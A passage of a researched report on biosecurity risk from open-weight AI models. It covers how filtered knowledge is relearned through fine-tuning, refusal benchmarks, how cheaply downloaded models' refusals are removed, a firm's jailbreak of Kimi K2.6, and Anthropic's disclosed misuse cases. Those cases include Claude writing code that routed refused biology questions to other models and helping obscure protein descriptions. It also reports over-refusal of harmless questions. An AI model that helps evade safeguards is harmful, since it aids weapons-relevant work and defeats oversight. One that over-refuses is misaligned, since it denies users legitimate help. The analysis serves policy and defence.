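Rathi and Radford argue that filtering can still help with monitoring, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to detect a dangerous request. But this helps only developers who host their models. They could even benefit from the retrieval problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest hosting a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive material.

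### Rebuilding knowledge from what is left

A filtered model may also be able to recover missing knowledge without search. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers of *Deep Ignorance*, ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that has passed a filter. Language models can sometimes infer a fact that no single document states by combining hints from several. A model that knows a lot of chemistry and general biology might be able to reconstruct some of the virology that its developer left out.

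The filtering experiments can't settle this. The models in *Deep Ignorance* weren't trained as chatbots, let alone to reason at length. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as those models, and Rathi and Radford's were smaller still. The evidence on size is mixed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap in medical knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is a good sign. But in Glarou and Jaggi's, undoing document filtering took no more text for the largest model than for the smallest. Rathi and Radford also warn that their trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

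Filters would probably miss more examples in a commercial model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered mainly English text, whereas the largest models learn from many languages and often from images too. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. A developer may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start training again.

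### The cost to legitimate biology

A filtered model may no longer be useful to biologists even if it scores well on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. A model filtered this way will probably be poor at virology, which a vaccine researcher needs, even if it is as good as before at history or high-school biology.

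Filtering out one subject also makes a model worse at neighbouring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their largest model got noticeably worse at biology questions and hardly worse at anything else. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology with word-level filtering and none in more distant subjects. Finer filters can reduce this damage, but they can't eliminate it while the same facts are useful for both medicine and misuse.

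Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering is more durable when it removes whole scientific fields than when it removes niche topics. Narrow filters, which biologists would object to least, may therefore be the easiest to undo. A vaccine laboratory could fine-tune a filtered model on the literature it needs, but an attacker would benefit from anything that makes this easy.

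Filtering is also a poor way to control behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hazardous biology is mostly precise knowledge, so this limitation matters less for biosecurity than for other uses of filtering.

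### Protein and genome models

Some biological models learn from sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, an open-weight model, learned from the DNA of a wide range of organisms, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The experiment couldn't show how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

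Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made that comparison for protein models. They trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size.

The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in sequence prediction. Filtering made almost no difference to the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in the influenza family. A filter that looks effective on viruses as a whole may therefore have very little effect for a particular virus.

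Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80 in computing power even for the largest. In this narrow setting, further training on harmless protein data alone also recovered part of the loss, though an unfiltered model given the same training still performed better.

The protein models needed up to 1.4 billion tokens to relearn, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. But sequence models are easier to restore because most of the relevant data is already public and organised, so nobody has to judge which of thousands of papers to include. They are also small compared with the leading language models, which keeps the computing cheap. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

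Sequence models may also carry less knowledge over from one subject to another than language models do. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from the training data and kept others, performance fell mostly on the removed families. The models seemed to need examples of a family to perform well on it. A language model can draw on explanations from related subjects, which may make its knowledge harder to remove cleanly. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the most sensitive sequence data might achieve more than filtering alone. They also caution that they measured how well models predict viral proteins, and that nobody can yet convert such scores into a risk of harm.

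### Which developers say they filter

O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. Their list, which isn't a full survey, includes none of the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

"Harmful content" can mean many things besides biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers on their list said precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filter worked. A company could truthfully claim to filter its data whether it had removed a few obviously dangerous documents or most of virology.

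OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, yet the modified model still came close to o3 on most biology tests. Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering, and suspect that success depends on how a developer carries it out. They can't say what went wrong, because model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so. The filter may have been too narrow, or a model of that size may have learned the subject from what remained. A developer can widen a narrow filter before its next release, but may have no way to stop a capable model from working out what was removed.

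## Independent tests of the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before publishing it remains unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that current testing practices miss risks specific to open weights because most of those practices were designed for hosted models. They proposed four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for testing in proportion to those risks. Only one of the 37 families met all four criteria and most met none, though this doesn't show that the other 36 are dangerous.

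Z.AI, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The company said it was concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks may be enough for written tests, but the 2025 laboratory trial needed eight weeks for the bench work alone.

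Much of the public evidence therefore comes from outsiders, who can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. They have tried to measure how accurately the models answer biology questions and which dangerous questions they will answer. These two results need to be considered separately, because a model that is accurate on biology may refuse dangerous questions, while a less accurate one may answer them all incorrectly. Neither result shows whether anyone has used a model to work on a weapon. The best evidence on that comes from Claude, a hosted model.

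### How capable the open models are

The most detailed government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and NIST announced that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, and about level overall with GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025.

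CAISI did not test GLM-5.2's knowledge of dangerous biology. Its closest tests were two sets of general science questions that include some biology. On graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On olympiad questions, it scored 74.5%, while three leading American models scored between 79% and 83%. The gap was much wider when CAISI asked models to rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test, and the same three models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%.

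GLM-5.2 looks closer to the best hosted models in science than in software. The gap in science may look small partly because scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to score higher. The science questions also don't test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, the skill that gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's tests.

Two other groups did look at biology. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which was based on a TechCrunch account. Guerra and her team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She didn't name the models or give scores when she described the work in October 2026, so it is hard to tell how close they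 were.

These findings agree with each other and fit the general pattern. OpenAI first treated a hosted product as High in biology in July 2025, five months before it released GPT-5.2. If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology as well as overall, an open-weight model has probably reached the level at which OpenAI began to take extra precautions. CAISI's results can't confirm this because they don't cover biology.

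In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), Guerra said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This is compatible with her finding on open models, because they can be close to the frontier even if the most capable models still lack the most dangerous abilities.

### Why the lag may be different in biology

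SecureBio and others cite a lag of about four months between the best open models and the best closed ones. Epoch AI published that figure in May 2026 and based it on an index that combines many benchmarks, few of which concern growing viruses.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ even within a single subject. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

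Open models can also be much further behind on the hardest tasks than their average scores suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it achieved the most serious type of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on 20 on average. The assessment covered only hacking. If biology follows the same pattern, an open model could be a few months behind the best models on most questions and much further behind on the few that stop a beginner.

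The lag may be longer in biology than in other subjects if a developer filters virology out of its training data. But it may be shorter, because outsiders can train an open model on specialist data after its release. The model's score on publication day may therefore understate what people will eventually do with it.

Biology might also keep pace because of distillation, which copies abilities from one model to another by training on the first model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. The seven include the makers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, all of which publish weights. Anthropic says its own experiments show that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology,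 and that it does not gain Claude's safeguards.

The claim is plausible but hard to assess, because Anthropic gives no figures for the biological effect and competes with the companies it accuses. It also seems to conflict with the research on data filtering, in which models trained without data on a subject performed poorly on it. Perhaps distillation improves a model's reasoning, which lets it do more with the biology it had already learned. If so, a model trained on filtered data would benefit less.

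Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. If so, a test run through those companies' services could be measuring Claude without the tester knowing. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

For an attacker, the relevant lag is between the models they can get help from. Suppose the best hosted model is four months ahead of the best open one but refuses every dangerous question. The open model is then more useful to the attacker, despite being weaker. The hosted model's filters keep four months of progress out of the attacker's reach, but they can't stop the attacker from getting help with anything the open model can already do.

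### Which questions the models refuse

SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of refusals, covering 542 questions and 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review.

The first part of the test has 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should not discuss even with verified scientists. The other 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but would also help an attacker, and SecureBio would let models answer them for verified scientists. The second part has 144 harmless questions, some deliberately close to dangerous topics, which a model should always answer.

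The researchers asked each model every question ten times, with no tools and no follow-up. Three small language models then voted on whether each reply contained the requested information. Replies with only general background were scored as refusals, but a partial answer counted as an answer even if it came with warnings. The three small models agreed about 96% of the time.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. The table gives a selection of the results. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the hosted models on 2 July, several weeks after the first test.

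| Model | Access | Refused, first test | Refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Hosted | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 47.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 41.1% | |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open weights | 37.1% | |
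| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 33.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hosted | 28.1% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open weights | 5.6% | |

gpt-oss-120b was the best open-weight model, and it still answered more than half of the dangerous questions. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer than 30%. But hosting a model doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series about 11–26%. The strictest models are a small group of recent hosted ones, mostly from Anthropic.

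Stricter models sometimes refused harmless questions too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered over 98%. Those it refused were mostly borderline, so it was still useful for ordinary biology. After Google changed Gemini, refusals of dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points and answers to harmless ones hardly changed, which suggests that a model can be made stricter without refusing many more harmless questions.

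Filters on Google's service accounted for none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in May, but almost all of them by July. Because Google hosts the model, it could add this protection for every user at once. Hosting also allowed OpenAI's and xAI's models to become more permissive over the same weeks, by 15 and 12 points respectively, so a strict score in one month does not guarantee a strict score in the next.

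Marshall and colleagues also found a topic on which nearly all of the 52 models failed, most of them by answering every question about it. They don't name the topic, for the same reason that the organisers of the 2023 hackathon kept their checklist private.

The scores measure how readily a model answers, not whether its answers are right. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the worst score, but it would be a poor guide if many of its answers were wrong. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues call their results an upper limit on access to information. But they didn't try to persuade models to answer after a refusal, use languages other than English, or hold long conversations, so a determined person would get more answers than these figures suggest.

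CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions, with similar results. The model answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Published methods for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored compliance and detail, but not accuracy.

SaferAI's result looks inconsistent with both, since GLM-5.2 reportedly refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. Many of SecureBio's questions are about things almost no legitimate user needs, while a dual-use task can look like ordinary research. CAISI saw this contrast in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop a working exploit when the request had no obviously criminal purpose.

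### What refusals are worth on a downloaded model

All these percentages describe the models as published. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and that many capable actors could obtain a highly capable open model and remove its refusals. The hackathon's organisers found much the same with Llama 2 in 2023, so three years of new models don't seem to have made removal much harder. Guerra said it was unclear whether anyone would ever build tamper-resistant safeguards, and that hosted models can be tampered with too.

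Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common search term for copies with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many are presumably small, old or duplicate models, so the number is better evidence that such copies are easy to find than that thousands of them are dangerous.

Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that it had bypassed Kimi K2.6's refusals in about a week without changing the weights. It reported that the model then produced dangerous material on several subjects and offered help with biological weapons. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, and CBS News does not report that any expert checked whether the biology was correct.

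An open model's BioTIER score therefore mostly measures how it responds to people who download it and don't try to modify it. Refusals still have some value, because they may put off a curious or impulsive person, and hosted services that run open models pass them on to their customers. But the difference between 47% and 33% can't matter much to someone prepared to use a modified copy.

Marshall and colleagues also counted how many of the 398 dangerous questions someone could get answered by putting each one to whichever model would answer it. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 in most of its attempts, and adding five more permissive models raised the total only to 388. The four leading hosted models tested in July together answered only around 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total.

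This is close to the comparison between published and hosted models that the controlled trials lacked, though it covers only willingness to answer. The rise from about 60% to 95% is a substantial increase in access, but it overstates what open weights add, because the older hosted models in the study also answered most of the questions. Developers can still retire those hosted models, which is impossible for DeepSeek-V3.1 because its weights are public.

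SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. This seems right for questions that an open model can answer correctly, but it is too strong for the hardest questions if closed models still answer those better. The refusal test doesn't show which questions those are.

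### What Anthropic found on its own service

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It believes no company had disclosed such evidence before. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. All of them worked from places where Anthropic does not offer its service and reached it through resellers or disguised connections.

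The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

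Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models automatically. Claude wrote much of the code after being told the aim was to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude later gave editorial help with the chikungunya research.

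In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mainly clerical.

Anthropic counts this as a success for its safeguards, and in a sense it was. But BioTIER shows that the two hosted models the researcher fell back on refuse fewer dangerous questions than gpt-oss-120b, the best open model, does. If a much more capable open model is available, people in this position can use it instead of Sonnet 4, and the filters on the stronger Claude models achieve less.

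The other three cases mostly got past the filters. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports.

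Anthropic says the filters worked as designed in the toxin cases, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Similar knowledge can be used to make a painkiller or a poison, and a filter that checks one message at a time can't distinguish the two purposes. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, made the same point in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

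Anthropic doesn't take the five cases as evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its reading of the cases because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The company also has an interest in showing that supervised access works.

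Anthropic's cases also provide almost no evidence about what a novice could do with a model. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled attackers. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training and colleagues, and some had laboratories, so their chance of success without a model (P₀ in the formula for added harm) was already fairly high. The disclosure is good evidence, though, that professionals want these models and will go to some trouble to get them.

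### What the developer of a downloaded model would have missed

If the same scientists had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would have had no blocked request to investigate. The developer couldn't have linked one account to another, noticed a military address in an otherwise ordinary grant application, or searched a month of activity for similar projects. It would have had nothing to report to a government.

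The contrast is less sharp when a company hosts an open model for its users. That company can keep records, add filters and ban customers, although the original developer may still be unable to see how the model is used. But hosting doesn't guarantee that anyone can monitor use. Some of the platform's traffic reached Claude through services that kept no record of the content, and its users kept getting access that way after the bans.

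A company can find misuse of a hosted model in its own records, while misuse of a downloaded model will usually come to light only through an informant, a police investigation or an attack. The five cases therefore don't show that Claude is misused more than open models, and the lack of a similar disclosure about Kimi or GLM doesn't show that nobody has misused them.

In one of Anthropic's cases outside biology, a researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to military institutions, used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic could read the exchanges with Claude and ban the accounts, but it had no control over the other model.

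## Publishing details other than the weights

A company that doesn't publish a model's weights still has to decide whether to publish other details, such as its training method, data and test results. Some of these details could help a person build, retrain or choose a model that will answer questions about viruses, even though the details themselves don't provide the answers.

### Who gains from each kind of detail

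Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing AI research makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An original idea mostly helps highly skilled groups that had almost reached it. Code mostly helps less skilled groups, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

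A lone attacker with little money can't do much with a training method, but a rival AI company or a government can. Publishing a method could still help the lone attacker indirectly, because a rival might use it to train a better model and then publish the weights for anyone to use.

Details about data carry a more direct risk. If a developer published the documents its filter removed, an attacker could skip the search for hazardous text, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. Even a list of the filter's search terms would show what specialists consider dangerous. But if the developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the filter works. A sensible compromise would be to publish how much text the filter removed and how the developer tested it, but keep the search terms and removed documents private.

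Published test results can show an attacker which model to use. SecureBio's public refusal scores show which models refuse least, though anyone could learn much the same by asking each model a few questions. Accuracy is harder for a beginner to judge. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial often couldn't tell good advice from bad, and a public ranking on virology questions would at least show such a person which model to trust. The extra help is probably small, since the few models that do best on virology questions also tend to lead rankings of general ability.

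Shevlane and Dafoe also warned AI researchers against borrowing their views on openness from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because the maker can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Research on making pathogens is different because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they left out the other benefits of publication, and their argument applies better to methods than to the results of safety tests. A government that learns from a test that a model is good at virology can tighten DNA screening without waiting for a vaccine.

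### GPT-2 and the cost of copying

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concern that the model could be used for fake news, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. It mentions biotechnology only as a field that has long debated what to publish.

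OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions of the model in May and August 2019 and the full version in November, nine months after announcing it. OpenAI called this approach staged release.

By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their copy. They used about $50,000 worth of computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to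 publish after talking to other researchers.

Withholding the weights while publishing a description of the model therefore gave OpenAI some months, which it used to give four research institutions access to the larger models and to watch online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. It did report people discussing misuse, and attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

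This is a small example of an attention hazard, in which a warning draws people's attention to the danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and thought the release strategy "could have been much better" whether or not withholding the model was right. GPT-2 was too weak to test whether staged release can prevent serious harm, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or governments.

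### Secrecy about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) omits the model's size, architecture and training method, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how OpenAI built the dataset. The report gives competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for these omissions.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the company's secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. He also told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), recorded the following month, he said that current models were not that capable but that open-sourcing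 powerful future ones would be irresponsible.

By Sutskever's account, then, safety would mostly become a reason for secrecy later. The secrecy did little to stop terrorists, who could not have afforded to train a model like GPT-4 even with full instructions. It mainly kept information from rival companies and perhaps governments. That could still have made people safer if one of them would otherwise have used the information to train a similar model and published its weights. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the information from rivals, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety argument influenced its decision.

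Critics objected most to the lack of information about training data. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the training set. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI could check what biological text GPT-4 had learned from.

### DeepSeek's training method

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. The method relies on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums. The model attempts each problem several times, the program rewards correct answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek scored each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem, so it did not need to train a second model as a judge.

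This stage cost $294,000, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's September 2025 article on the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Training the base model had cost about $6 million, so the new method accounted for less than 5% of the total. A group that can download a good base model avoids most of the expense, so a published method is much more useful when someone has also published suitable weights.

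DeepSeek didn't publish its training data or many of its settings, and other groups quickly tried to fill the gaps. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, which aimed to reproduce the entire process and share its code and data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys these efforts. One group fine-tuned a published model with 32 billion weights and scored 72.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own small version of R1, which was built on a model of the same size.

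These results don't show how much the published method helped, because most of the training sets in that comparison contained reasoning written by R1. Groups could train on that reasoning without knowing how DeepSeek trained R1. Other groups used reinforcement learning directly, and Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, thought their results showed that the method probably works without examples copied from another company's model. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

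Little of this work was about biology. None of the nine training sets in the survey's main comparison specialises in it, and most concentrate on mathematics and code. A program can check a sum, but it can't tell whether advice about a failed cell culture is right unless an expert has already supplied the answer. Biology training was also the least useful of OpenAI's three changes to gpt-oss. DeepSeek's paper is more likely to have had an indirect effect. If its method made later open-weight models better at reasoning in general, it probably made them somewhat better at diagnosing failed experiments too, though nobody seems to have measured this.

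The paper also clearly helped people judge the model. Peer reviewers got DeepSeek to explain more about the kinds of data it had used and about safety. Tunstall said that without a norm of sharing this information, it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. Still, what DeepSeek published was more useful for building a similar model than for judging R1's biological risk, which would require knowing more about the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls for structured documentation of training data and independent audits.

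### What system cards leave out

The argument for disclosure is strongest for biological test results, because companies use them to justify releasing their models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts. The checklist includes, for example, how many questions a test has, who marked the answers, which safeguards were active, how well human experts did on it, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

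*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, yet all three omitted seven of the checklist's items. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model to perform as well as it could, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

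Some omissions changed how test results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. On the harder multiple-answer version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio made its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but readers needed to know that an easier format might hide a gain.

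Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it performed well. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favored Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

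Neither correction required anyone to publish dangerous biological information. A test's format, the number of questions and the experts' average score are useless for making a virus. The example questions are the most obvious hazard among the items missing from all three reports, and detailed advice on getting the best performance from a model might also help an attacker. Most of what outsiders need to check a claim about biological risk is therefore safe to publish.

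### Private questions

Test makers have reason to keep their questions private, because the questions or answers may be hazardous and because a model trained on them may score well without having the skill being tested. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio publishes the test's scores and method, and shares the questions on request with organisations that have a record of work in biosecurity or AI safety.

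This arrangement has worked fairly well. Reed and colleagues could compare the two formats because SecureBio had described the test and run it on several companies' models. Pannu (2025) also cited the results in written testimony to a US House committee, as evidence that some language models outperform expert virologists. Neither she nor the legislators needed to see the full set of questions.

A company's private test is harder to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test of 33 private questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done. One question would reveal little to an attacker and wouldn't spoil the rest of the test.

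### Sharing with some people but not others

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for whole reports. A developer would leave sensitive details out of the public version, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. The public would then rely on that body as well as the developer. The body must also be free to disagree with the developer. METR's account of the gpt-oss review was less reassuring on this point because OpenAI had the right to review it before publication.

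OpenAI tried giving partners restricted access to GPT-2, either under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement took extensive negotiation and that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. They also noted that every additional partner increases the chance of a leak. In 2022, someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

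Developers may also prefer friendly reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that researchers can publish unflattering results without fear of exclusion from the next test.

People who decide what to remove from a publication can also be too cautious. In an account recorded by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans described an information-hazard review in which reviewers disagreed widely. The most cautious had the most influence, because removals tended to continue until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant hazard. Restrictions can also slow defenders. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for a proposal to sort biological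 data into security levels, though its author finds the case for tiered access compelling.

### Is there evidence of misuse?

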